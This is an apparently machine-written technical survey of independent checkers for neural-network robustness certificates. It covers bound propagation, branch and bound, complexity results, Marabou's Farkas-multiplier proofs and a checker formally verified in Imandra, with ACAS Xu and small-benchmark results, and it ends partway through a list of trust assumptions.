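# Independent checkers for machine-found robustness certificates of neural networks

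## Finding a robustness certificate and checking one

A robustness certificate for a neural network is data that a program can use to confirm that no small change to a given input alters the network's classification. Certificates come from verifiers, which are programs that try to prove or refute a stated property of a network. Engineers apply verifiers to image classifiers and to controllers such as ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose network turns five measurements of an approaching aircraft into one of five advisories. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call ACAS Xu the field's oldest benchmark in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

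Verifiers are large programs. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that verifiers are as prone to error as any other software, and that they manipulate many equations in rounded arithmetic, which adds further errors. One remedy is to let the verifier search for a proof and have a small program, the checker, examine the result. If the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier can waste time but cannot get a false proof accepted.

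### Networks, margins and local robustness

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a nonlinear function to the results. In most of the networks that verifiers handle, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Each ReLU has two phases: active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single linear function, so it is hard to analyse because there are many possible combinations of phases.

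Even tiny networks can be hard to understand. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two, each with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The first has weights of 1, 0 and -1, and a line of algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. These results suggest that it also computes roughly the maximum, but no list of samples can establish how it behaves on other inputs.

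A classifier has one output score per class and picks the class with the highest. Local robustness is the property that every input within a stated distance of a given input receives the same classification, which is how Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, defines it formally. The usual distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the permitted inputs form a box. Verifiers work with margins: the score of the correct class minus that of a rival class. Robustness holds where every margin stays positive across the box. (Cordeiro and colleagues use a neighbouring definition, in which the output scores may move by at most a small amount. A network can satisfy either one and fail the other.)

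A verifier is given the property in negated form and must determine whether the box contains a counterexample, a permitted input on which the network violates the property. SAT means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT means that none does. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

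### Bounding and splitting in a small example

Let a network have one input x, which may range over [-1, 1], and let its margin be

m(x) = 0.25 + x - ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x).

For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns x and the second returns 0, so m = 0.25 + x - x = 0.25. For x < 0, the first returns 0 and the second returns -x, and m is again 0.25. The margin is therefore 0.25 everywhere in the box, so the network is robust on the whole box.

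A verifier starts with bound propagation because a network with thousands of ReLUs has too many combinations of phases to check them all at the outset. From limits on the input, bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's values. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, finds the lower limit of a weighted sum by using the lower limit of each value with a positive weight and the upper limit of each value with a negative weight. Here x is at least -1, ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(-x) is at least 0, so m ≥ 0.25 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1.75. This bound is correct but too loose to prove robustness. For m to reach it, x would have to be -1 while ReLU(x) was 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it treats the terms as independent, although they all depend on x.

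Many tools therefore carry linear functions of the input through the layers, an approach that *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes as fast and popular. On [-1, 1], ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(-x) lies above the line -αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting both bounds into the formula gives m ≥ -0.25 + (0.5 - α)x. The lowest value of the right-hand side over the box is -0.75 when α = 0 and -0.25 when α = 0.5, which is the best bound any α gives. The tool has to search for a good α, but a checker that receives it only has to redo one line of arithmetic.

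The lower bound is still negative, though, so it doesn't settle whether the property holds. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this outcome a false alarm when the property does hold, and gives it as the reason for the next step, branch and bound. The verifier splits the query into cases and bounds each one separately. It can divide the input box, or it can take a ReLU whose input may have either sign and treat its active and inactive phases as separate cases.

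Splitting the example at 0 is not enough if the verifier uses only plain interval bounds. The lower bound is 0.25 + 0 - 1 + 0 = -0.75 on [0, 1] and the same on [-1, 0]. Further halving eventually works. On a piece of width w to one side of 0, the interval bound is 0.25 - w, so sixteen pieces of width 0.125 each give m ≥ 0.125, which proves the property. Fixing the ReLU phases needs only two cases instead of sixteen, provided the verifier uses the phases to simplify the expression. For x ≥ 0, it can replace ReLU(x) with x and ReLU(-x) with 0, so x cancels and 0.25 remains. The case x ≤ 0 works the same way.

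*Closing the Loop* (2026) warns that naively splitting neurons may not tighten the bounds at all, because standard bound propagation handles each neuron on its own and does not pass the split condition along. The verifier β-CROWN avoids this by adding the condition to the bound with a multiplier, which it optimises together with the slopes.

In a larger network the cases form a tree. Each branching fixes one more ReLU, and the verifier runs bound propagation again at every node, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes. The verifier returns UNSAT once a bound at every leaf rules out a counterexample. Isac and colleagues note that the tree can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, which is why tools put so much effort into choosing splits.

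### Why "no counterexample" needs a proof

When a verifier returns SAT, it can also return the counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on that input and looking at the scores. This check doesn't depend on the verifier being correct, and it also works on the deployed program, including any rounding or conversion introduced during deployment. An UNSAT answer covers infinitely many inputs, so running the network on individual inputs cannot establish it. Isac and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, no existing verifier produced proofs for its UNSAT answers.

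Complexity theory explains part of the asymmetry. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean polynomial in the size of the question. In coNP, every "no" has such evidence. The question "does a counterexample exist?" is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof and closed them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

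The first gap was that the original argument used the counterexample itself as evidence without showing that some counterexample has a short description. A real number may need arbitrarily many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the phase of each ReLU, active or inactive, as evidence. Once the phases are fixed, finding a counterexample that matches them is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. By a standard theorem about linear programs, if such a counterexample exists, there is one of polynomial size.

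The other half shows hardness by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. Solving the puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause, a list of three alternatives, contains at least one that holds. The network has an input for each variable and a small component for each clause. This component computes 1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - c), where a, b and c are the three alternatives written as 0 or 1, and returns 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Another component must force the inputs to be exactly 0 or 1, but the one in the 2017 proof accepted every number between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(0.5 - x) + ReLU(x - 0.5) - 0.5, which is zero only at 0 and at 1. An input that passes all these tests is a solution to the puzzle, so a fast method for finding counterexamples would also solve 3SAT quickly. The theorem still holds despite the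 error in the 2017 proof. Katz and colleagues had already repaired this half differently in an extended version of their article, but that version still lacked the bound on the size of the counterexample.

Local robustness is the opposite question, and Wurm proves that deciding it for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. If every true UNSAT answer had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, this problem would also be in NP, so NP would equal coNP. Isac and colleagues draw this conclusion and note that whether NP equals coNP is a major open problem. Most theorists expect that the two classes differ. If they are right, every certificate format will require extremely long certificates for some queries. Better search cannot remove that limit, because it applies to the certificates themselves.

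Making the networks simpler does not help much. The problem stays coNP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that it is coNP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons. The hard cases also do not all depend on precisely aligned weights that a little noise would disrupt. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even with Gaussian noise of size 1/2048 on every weight.

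These are all worst-case results, and Soltanalian says that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound. Bournez and colleagues observe that, in practice, the amount of computation complete solvers need depends on the number of unstable neurons, which are those that can be either active or inactive within the input box. A query with few unstable neurons can have a short certificate even if the network is large.

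### Certificate, checker and trusted base

Computer scientists had separated finding from checking in other fields well before anyone tried it on neural networks. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the sender of untrusted code includes a proof that the code satisfies the receiving machine's safety rules, for instance that it never reads memory outside its own area. The receiving machine computes from the code the conditions it must meet to be safe, then checks that the proof establishes exactly those conditions. The check does not depend on who wrote the code or how they found the proof. If somebody tampers with the code on the way, the machine runs it only if the proof is still valid for the altered code, in which case that code is also safe.

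SAT solvers, which are programs for solving logic problems such as 3SAT, are a closer parallel. A solver prints a solution if it finds one, and otherwise it can write a proof log, a list of intermediate conclusions that ends in a contradiction. For example, the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" cannot all be true, and a log showing this needs only two lines, "a" and "contradiction". To check the first line, the checker assumes that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false, so a must be true. With a true, the last two clauses also force b to be both true and false, which confirms the contradiction. The solver may have found these lines through heuristics or luck, but the checker does not contain any of the solver's search code.

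A neural network's robustness certificate is data that the verifier outputs with its result so that another program can confirm the result without repeating the search. In the running example, it could be the tree with two leaves. The checker must then confirm that the tree starts from the same network and box as the query, that the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 together cover the box, that each leaf replaces the ReLUs correctly for its case, and that the sums come to 0.25. If the verifier had omitted the negative half, its certificate would fail the coverage check. The sixteen-piece tree would also work, but it is longer. Isac and colleagues use a tree of this kind whose leaves hold Farkas certificates, which are multipliers that combine linear constraints into an obvious contradiction such as 0.25 ≤ 0.

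The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee robustness. Using certificates removes the verifier from this base, leaving the checker, the code that reads in the network and the property, and the compiler and hardware. Isac and colleagues propose to trust their checker because it is simple. It walks through a tree and adds up rows of numbers, without any division. Soundness matters most in a checker, because accepting a bad certificate could make a network pass as robust when it isn't, while rejecting a good one is only a nuisance.

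### Four questions that an accepted certificate raises

Four separate conditions must hold before a claim that a network is robust is secure, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Robustness is a narrower claim than safety, so a checker's acceptance of a robustness certificate does not show that the network is safe.

1. Is the proof valid? This is the checker's own business. In the example it comes down to two cases and a little algebra, and the verifier's reputation has no bearing on it.

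2. Is the checker correct? A small program can still have a bug, such as a test for coverage that ignores the endpoints of an interval. One can read the code, test it, or prove it correct in a theorem prover, software in which people write definitions and proofs for mechanical checking. The last option moves the trust to the theorem prover and to the definitions.

3. Is the checked model the one that runs? Proof-carrying code has an advantage here, since the machine examines the very code that it will execute. Verifiers read a network from a file in the ONNX format, and Cordeiro and colleagues stress that the proof therefore concerns the translated network, which may differ from the original. ONNX has no formal semantics: its documentation explains the convolution operator in one vague sentence and leaves details of other operators to the manuals of other software. Rounding opens a further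 gap, because sound verifiers bound the value that full-precision arithmetic would give, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes, and a deployed network rounds.

4. Is the property the right one? VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, has no formal semantics either, and a robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines of it for an image classifier. Users must also negate the property by hand. If a class has two rivals, the negation of "both margins are positive" is "at least one margin is not positive". Someone who writes "neither margin is positive" may receive UNSAT, with a perfectly valid proof, for a network that is not robust.

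A faithful specification can still leave out what people care about. Bollig remarks that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. People can define robustness mathematically, so verifiers prove that instead. A network can therefore be locally robust on a box even if it mistakes a dog for a cat at every point in it.

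## Marabou's proofs that no counterexample exists

Marabou is an open-source verifier that combines case splits with linear programming, which it uses to look for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable within given bounds. In 2022, Isac and colleagues extended it to output a proof with each UNSAT answer. The proof is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split a case, and each branch ends in a short calculation that rules out a counterexample in that case.

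### From a network to rows and bounds

Marabou turns a query into a list of variables, a lower and an upper bound for each, a set of linear equations and a list of the ReLUs. In the running example the margin is m(x) = 0.25 + x - ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) for x in [-1, 1], and a counterexample is an input with m ≤ 0. Let z stand for -x, p for ReLU(x) and q for ReLU(-x). The equations, or rows, are:

- R1: x + z = 0
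- R2: p - x - s = 0
- R3: q - z - t = 0
- R4: k + x - p + q - m = 0

R1 defines z and R4 defines the margin. Every row must equal zero, so the constant 0.25 becomes a variable k with lower and upper bounds of 0.25. The extra variables s and t have a lower bound of 0, so R2 amounts to p ≥ x and R3 to q ≥ -x. Both inequalities hold for any ReLU. The variables x and z lie in [-1, 1], p and q lie in [0, 1], s and t are at most 2, and m lies in [-1.75, 0]. The upper bound on m is the negated property. Marabou keeps the two nonlinear conditions, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(z), in a separate list.

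*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme that rows like R2 and R3 follow. Before the search starts, Marabou adds a variable for each such inequality, so that a later case split only has to change bounds. In the 2022 paper, a split that makes a ReLU active adds the equation "output = input" as a new row instead.

### Farkas' lemma

Let A be the matrix of coefficients, with one line per row, let V be the list of variables, and let l and u be the lists of lower and upper bounds. In the form that Isac and colleagues use, Farkas' lemma states that exactly one of these is true:

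- Some V satisfies AV = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u.
- There is a list of multipliers w, one per row, such that wᵀAV < 0 for every V with l ≤ V ≤ u.

The two alternatives cannot both be true, because if AV = 0, then wᵀAV = 0, which is not negative. The harder half of the lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. The multipliers are useful as certificates because every true claim that no solution exists has one, and it contains only one number per row of A.

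Checking the multipliers takes little work. The checker multiplies each row by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives a single expression such as -k - q + s + m. It then computes the expression's largest possible value, using the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative one. If that value is below zero, the expression can never be zero, so the rows and bounds contradict each other.

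No such multipliers exist for the running example as it stands. The values x = 0, p = 0.5, q = 0 and m = -0.25 satisfy all four rows (with z = 0, s = 0.5 and t = 0). They even satisfy the extra constraint p ≤ (x + 1)/2, which gives the linear relaxation its best bound, m ≥ -0.25. They are not a counterexample, because ReLU(0) is 0, not 0.5, but since they solve the linear part of the query, Marabou has to split.

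### The two-leaf proof

Splitting on the first ReLU gives one case with x ≥ 0 and p = x, and another with x ≤ 0 and p = 0. In terms of bounds, p = x means s ≤ 0. Each case now has its own contradiction:

| | Case x ≥ 0 | Case x ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds the split adds | x ≥ 0, s ≤ 0 | x ≤ 0, p ≤ 0 |
| Multipliers for R1, R2, R3, R4 | 0, -1, 0, -1 | 1, 0, 1, -1 |
| Sum of the rows | -k - q + s + m | -k + p - t + m |
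| Largest value | -0.25 - 0 + 0 + 0 = -0.25 | -0.25 + 0 - 0 + 0 = -0.25 |

When x ≥ 0, subtracting R2 and R4 cancels x and p and leaves m = 0.25 + q - s. Since q ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0, m is at least 0.25, which contradicts m ≤ 0. When x ≤ 0, R3 gives ReLU(-x) ≥ -x, which offsets the negative x in the margin, so m is again at least 0.25.

The certificate is therefore a tree with the original query at the root, two children for the two phases of the first ReLU, and four multipliers at each leaf. In larger proofs a child can itself be split, and every path must end in a leaf with a contradiction. If the bounds at a leaf contradict each other directly, for instance because a variable must be at least 0.25 and at most 0, the leaf only has to store which variable it is.

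The encoding affects the size of the tree. If R3 were missing, nothing in the case x ≤ 0 would connect q to x, so Marabou would also have to split on the second ReLU, and the tree would have three leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that on real networks the number of splits largely determines the size of the proof.

### Where the multipliers come from

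Marabou gets the multipliers during the search from Simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programs, which it runs at every node of the tree. Simplex keeps an assignment that satisfies all the rows but may break some bounds. It repairs the assignment step by step, rewriting the rows as it goes by adding multiples of one to another. It stops with UNSAT when some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, or when a row shows that a variable cannot be brought within its bounds.

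Every rewritten row is still a combination of the original rows, so Marabou only needs to track which combination. Isac and colleagues record this by adding a separate variable to each original row. After any amount of rewriting, the coefficients of these variables in a row are the multipliers that produce it from the original rows.

Bound tightening complicates these proofs because verifiers constantly derive new bounds from old ones, and a contradiction may rest on a long chain of them. A run can include many thousands of tightenings, many of them irrelevant to the final contradiction, so storing a proof of each would be wasteful. Marabou instead stores two lists of multipliers per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound. Both lists refer back to what the paper calls ground bounds, the ones that come with the query or from a split.

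Suppose that a row has the form v = Σ cⱼvⱼ. The new upper bound on v is

u′(v) = Σ cⱼu′(vⱼ) over positive cⱼ + Σ cⱼl′(vⱼ) over negative cⱼ.

The stored multipliers follow the same pattern. If U(v) and L(v) are the lists for the upper and lower bounds of v, then

U(v) = Σ cⱼU(vⱼ) over positive cⱼ + Σ cⱼL(vⱼ) over negative cⱼ + the multipliers of the row itself.

The rule for lower bounds swaps the roles of U and L. All lists start at zero, because a ground bound needs no justification. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, U(v) - L(v) gives the multipliers for the leaf.

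The paper's own example is a chain of two ReLUs. The first has input b₁ = x₁ - x₂ and output f₁, and the second has input b₂ = -2f₁ and output f₂, which is also the output of the network. The query asks whether f₂ can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is in [2, 3] and x₂ is in [-1, 1]. Take the case in which both ReLUs are active, so that f₁ = b₁ and b₂ ≥ 0:

1. From b₁ = x₁ - x₂ it follows that b₁ ≥ 2 - 1 = 1. The stored list is one copy of this row.
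2. From f₁ = b₁ it follows that f₁ ≥ 1. The list becomes one copy of the row for b₁ and one copy of f₁ = b₁.
3. From b₂ = -2f₁ it follows that b₂ ≤ -2. Marabou multiplies the previous list by -2 and adds one copy of the row for b₂.

The last bound contradicts b₂ ≥ 0. The final multipliers are -2 for the first row, 1 for the row b₂ = -2f₁ and -2 for f₁ = b₁. Adding the rows with these multipliers gives -2x₁ + 2x₂ - b₂, whose largest value is -4 + 2 - 0 = -2. The proof does not include the intermediate bounds on b₁ and f₁, and it would omit them however long the chain was.

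After a split, Marabou treats the new bounds as ground bounds and resets their lists to zero. The lists that a child inherits for other variables stay valid. A split can only tighten the ground bounds, so an old list justifies a bound at least as tight as before.

### Lemmas for deductions that use a ReLU

Some bounds follow from the ReLU itself, and no combination of rows yields them unless the rows include a suitable equation. For example, a ReLU's output is never smaller than its input, so an upper bound of 5 on the output is also an upper bound on the input. Isac and colleagues therefore store each such step in the tree as a lemma, which contains the new bound, the multipliers that justify the bound it came from, and the name of the rule that links the two. The new bound then counts as a ground bound in that node and everywhere below it.

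The checker accepts a fixed list of rules, and the 2022 version has five. For a ReLU with input b and output f:

- a positive lower bound on f is also a lower bound on b;
- a positive lower bound on b is also a lower bound on f;
- any upper bound on f is also an upper bound on b;
- if b cannot be positive, f is at most 0;
- a positive upper bound on b is also an upper bound on f.

These rules can avoid a lot of splitting. The paper's proof tree for the chain of two ReLUs has three leaves, but a single node is enough. Since f₁ is a ReLU output, it cannot be negative, so b₂ = -2f₁ is at most 0. The fourth rule then gives f₂ ≤ 0 at the root, which contradicts the query's requirement that f₂ ≥ 0.25. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a lemma of the same form, with the same row.

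The method works for ReLU and other functions made of linear pieces, such as absolute value or max pooling, because a finite number of splits reduces them to linear equations. The paper leaves smooth functions such as the sigmoid for later work.

### The checker

The checker receives the query and the tree, and it first confirms that the rows, bounds and ReLUs at the root match the query. Then it walks through the tree, going down one branch before it starts on the next. At each node it

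1. updates its own copy of the rows and bounds with what the split added;
2. checks every lemma, which means recomputing the bound it started from and confirming that the rule is on the list;
3. if the node has children, confirms that they are the two phases of one ReLU in the query;
4. if the node is a leaf, adds up the rows with the stored multipliers and confirms that the largest value is negative.

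Simplex repeatedly rewrites rows by solving them for a different variable, which requires dividing by that variable's coefficient. If the coefficient is tiny, the division magnifies any rounding error already in the row, and the error carries into later rows. The checker always works from the original rows and only multiplies and adds. Isac and colleagues give this as a reason why its arithmetic is more stable than the verifier's.

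The multipliers may well contain rounding errors, since Simplex computed them. These errors often do no harm, because the lemma does not require one particular list of multipliers. In the case x ≥ 0, suppose that Marabou had stored -1.001 instead of -1 for R2. Then x and p no longer cancel, and the sum gains the terms 0.001x - 0.001p (the coefficient of s also changes slightly, but s is at most 0). The largest value rises from -0.25 to -0.249, which is still negative, so the proof remains valid. Rounding errors become a problem when the contradiction is about as small as the errors.

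### The ACAS Xu experiment

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu benchmark, which consists of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They checked four properties on each network, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them. The proofs for these contained over 1.46 million leaves, an average of roughly 13,000 per query.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, but a tree with even one bad leaf does not prove its claim. The checker accepted 97 of the 113 proofs (86%) completely. Most of the other 16 had only a few bad leaves, but the proof for one query had many. The paper speculates that this query contains something numerically awkward, such as equations with very small coefficients.

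A rejected leaf can mean that Marabou's answer is wrong, or only that its proof is faulty. To find out which, the team passed each of the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. Such solvers usually avoid rounding errors but are far too slow to verify a whole network. A single leaf is a much smaller problem because the splits above it have already fixed many of the ReLUs. cvc5 found all 77 to be UNSAT, in under 20 seconds each, so the experiment found no wrong answers from Marabou. However, the conclusion for the 16 queries concerned depends on both cvc5 and the checker being correct. The paper suggests that a solver that produces its own proofs could supply a replacement for the faulty leaf, which would avoid having to trust the solver.

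Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. For the experiment, the team switched off the bound-tightening components that they had not yet adapted to record multipliers, and the 5.7% does not include any speed Marabou lost as a result. Two years later, Wu and colleagues reported that proof production still worked with only some of Marabou's features, which did not include parallel search.

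Checking took less time than solving. The paper gives the difference as "a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took a third or two thirds of the solving time. Either reduction is modest compared with the one for a counterexample, which can be checked with one run of the network. The proof checker still has to visit every leaf that the search produced.

### What remains to trust in the C++ checker

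The original checker is a C++ program that nobody had proved correct. In Marabou 2.0 it is part of the verifier. Wu and colleagues describe it as a class that Marabou calls after reaching an UNSAT answer. This makes it convenient for catching errors in the search but only weakly independent, because it runs in the same process and on a query that Marabou itself has read in.

The checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. Avoiding division makes large errors less likely, but sums and products still get rounded, and the final test is whether a number is below zero. In standard double precision, 0.3 - 0.1 - 0.2 comes out as about -0.00000000000000003 instead of 0. If that were the largest value at a leaf, a checker without a safety margin would wrongly find a contradiction. The 77 rejected leaves show that numerical problems do occur in these proofs, but the team sent only those leaves to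 cvc5, so this check could not detect any leaves the checker wrongly accepted. To address both problems, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues began rewriting the checker in the theorem prover Imandra, with exact arithmetic (*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2023).

A third gap lies outside the checker. Marabou simplifies each query before the search begins, and the 2022 version does this before it starts recording a proof. According to Wu and colleagues, this stage repeatedly tightens bounds, removes ReLUs whose phase is already known, merges equal variables and renumbers the rest. A mistake here can result in a proof about a different query from the original. If a bug turned the bound x ≥ -1 into x ≥ 0 in the running example, Marabou could produce a valid proof for the smaller box, which leaves out the negative inputs. Even a flawless checker would accept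 that proof if it compared it only with the simplified query.

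## A checker proved correct in the Imandra theorem prover

Remi Desmartin, Omri Isac and four colleagues rewrote Marabou's C++ checker in Imandra, which is a programming language as well as a theorem prover, so that they could use exact arithmetic and prove the code correct. They did not try to verify Marabou itself, because they consider that close to infeasible for such a large library.

In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues had a working checker but had proved only some linear algebra facts about it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) added a proof for the core of the checker, the arithmetic at the leaves. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) completed the proof for whole trees.

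### The program

Imandra's users write programs in a subset of OCaml and state theorems about them in the same language, so the theorems describe the code that runs. Proving something about a C++ program usually requires writing a mathematical model of it first, and the model may differ from the code.

The checker receives a query and a proof tree. The query consists of the matrix A, the lists l and u of lower and upper bounds, and a list C of ReLUs. Each ReLU is a triple (b, f, aux), where b is the input, f the output and aux the difference f - b. In the running example the first ReLU is (x, p, s), since row R2 defines s as p - x. A tree is either a leaf with a list of multipliers or a node with a split and two subtrees, so the two-leaf proof becomes:

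Node (ReLU (x, p, s), Leaf [1, 0, 1, -1], Leaf [0, -1, 0, -1])

At a node, the function check_tree confirms that the ReLU is in C and computes each child's bounds. It sets the upper bound of b and both bounds of f to 0 for the inactive phase, and the lower bound of b and both bounds of aux to 0 for the active phase. The matrix stays the same. To cover proofs that divide the input box, the function also accepts a split of any single variable at a constant k, with one child for values up to k and the other for values from k up.

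### The soundness theorem

A solution of the query is a list of values s that satisfies As = 0 and l ≤ s ≤ u and obeys every ReLU in C. The theorem that Desmartin and colleagues proved is:

If check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) returns true, then the query (A, u, l, C) has no solution.

The theorem assumes that the matrix, the bounds and the list of variables have matching lengths, and that every ReLU split in the tree T belongs to a ReLU in C. The Imandra version wraps check_tree in a larger function that also tests the structure of its input, so users do not have to assume that these conditions hold.

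The theorem covers only soundness, so it takes experiments to show whether the checker accepts good proofs.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with a single leaf. Suppose the multipliers combine the rows into the expression α₁x₁ + ... + αₙxₙ, which is 0 for every solution. For each positive αᵢ, the checker adds αᵢ(uᵢ - xᵢ), and for each negative αᵢ it adds -αᵢ(xᵢ - lᵢ). These terms cannot be negative while the variables are within their bounds, so a solution would make the total at least 0. But the variables cancel and leave a constant, which is the same largest value that the C++ checker computes. If this constant is negative, there is no solution. In the case x ≥ 0 of the running example, the rows combine to -k - q + s + m. The checker adds k - 0.25, q, -s and -m, and the total is -0.25.

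This argument is the easier half of Farkas' lemma. The team left the harder half out of the Imandra proof because soundness does not depend on it. Proving the easier half takes nearly 200 lines, including auxiliary lemmas. The team stated this half for lists of linear equations and inequalities instead of matrices, because lists suit Imandra's automation better and existing proofs of the matrix version rely on extensive matrix libraries. They then had to prove separately that if the list has no solution, neither does the original query with its matrix and bounds.

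The next step is to show that any solution of the query at a node that splits a ReLU would also be a solution for at least one of the node's children. If b ≤ 0, then f = 0, so the solution also fits the bounds of the inactive child. If b ≥ 0, then f = b and aux = 0, so it fits the bounds of the active child. This argument takes two lines on paper, but in Imandra the team had to go through the positions in the lists of bounds and treat those that the split changes separately from the rest.

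Induction over the tree completes the proof. The leaves have no solutions, and a node whose two children have none cannot have one either, so the root has none. Imandra automatically derived this induction scheme from the definition of check_tree, but the researchers had to supply lemmas, such as one showing that a child's bounds still have the right length.

### Exact fractions and plain lists

Imandra represents numbers as fractions whose numerators and denominators can be any size. The checker only adds, multiplies and compares, so its results are exact if its inputs are fractions. In this arithmetic 0.3 - 0.1 - 0.2 is exactly 0, and a leaf whose largest value is 0 correctly fails the check. Marabou's multipliers still contain rounding errors, but the checker treats them as exact numbers and tests whether they produce a contradiction.

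Exact numbers take up more and more space as a calculation proceeds. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, but the exact product of two of them can need 106, and a long sum of such products can need more. A floating-point program avoids this growth by rounding every result to 53 bits.

The verified checker stores rows and bounds as linked lists, a choice that also favours proof over speed. Reaching the hundredth entry in a linked list means stepping through the 99 before it. In 2023 Desmartin and colleagues compared lists with sparse vectors, which keep their entries in a search tree. Sparse vectors give faster access and avoid errors from lists of different lengths, but Imandra already had verified functions and properties for lists, so the team concentrated its proofs on lists.

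### What checking costs

The 2023 version has an optional mode that accepts Marabou's lemmas, the bounds it deduced with a ReLU rule, without checking them. These are the checking times for five ACAS Xu proofs, in seconds:

| Network, property | C++ | Lists, full check | Lists, lemmas unchecked | Sparse, full check | Sparse, lemmas unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,9), 3 | 5.1 | 878 | 167 | 4,785 | 15 |
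| (2,9), 4 | 5.7 | 1,020 | 207 | 8,818 | 11 |
| (3,7), 3 | 10.6 | 1,494 | 300 | 1,639 | 25 |
| (5,7), 3 | 2.6 | 311 | 58 | 12,276 | 50 |
| (5,9), 3 | 15.1 | 2,210 | 425 | 6,265 | 31 |

With lists, a full check took between 120 and 180 times as long as in C++, and the slowest took 37 minutes. With sparse vectors and no lemma checks, the checking time was within a factor of three of the C++ time on four of the five proofs. But this mode accepts Marabou's lemmas without checking them, and lemmas account for most of a typical proof's size and checking time.

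For the 2025 version, Desmartin and colleagues used two benchmarks with small networks. The first network has 137 ReLUs and predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The second has 32 ReLUs and steers a robot. Marabou produced 293 proofs for the first benchmark and 213 for the second, and the team checked the 456 proofs smaller than 5 MB. The Imandra checker and the C++ checker both accepted all of them. This is good evidence that the verified checker accepts valid proofs, but the experiment revealed no errors by the C++ checker that exact arithmetic would have caught.

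On the collision benchmark, Marabou took an average of 5.40 seconds per query, the C++ checker 0.003 and the Imandra checker 24.64. On the robot benchmark, the averages were 5.62, 0.03 and 26.72 seconds. The paper reports that Imandra was slower by a factor of 4.56 to 4.76, but this is relative to Marabou's solving time. Compared with the C++ checker, Imandra took roughly 8,000 times as long on the first benchmark and 900 times as long on the second.

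The team suspects that exact arithmetic and the choice of data structures cause most of the difference, but has not measured how much each contributes. It also tentatively suggests that Imandra's checking time grows in proportion to Marabou's solving time, but the averages for the two benchmarks are too similar to test this. Half a minute per query is acceptable if engineers certify a controller once before release. The results give less reason for optimism about larger networks, because the tested networks are tiny and the team had already excluded the largest proofs.

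### What the theorem leaves out

The checker's main omission is Marabou's lemmas. The 2024 preprint includes part of the proof they need, showing that multipliers can justify the bound a lemma starts from. By 2025 the team had also implemented the ReLU rules in Imandra but had not proved them sound, so it switched lemmas off in Marabou for the experiment. In the code printed in the 2025 paper, check_tree ignores any lemmas in the tree, so it would reject a proof that depended on one. Ignoring them is safe but limits what the checker can handle, since Desmartin and colleagues call the lemmas key to scaling up.

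Even for a proof without lemmas, users have to trust several things that the theorem does not cover:

- Imandra itself, including its arithmetic. A bug in the prover could let a false theorem through. The team believes that other provers, such as Isabelle or Rocq, could reproduce the work, and this would make it less dependent on Imandra.
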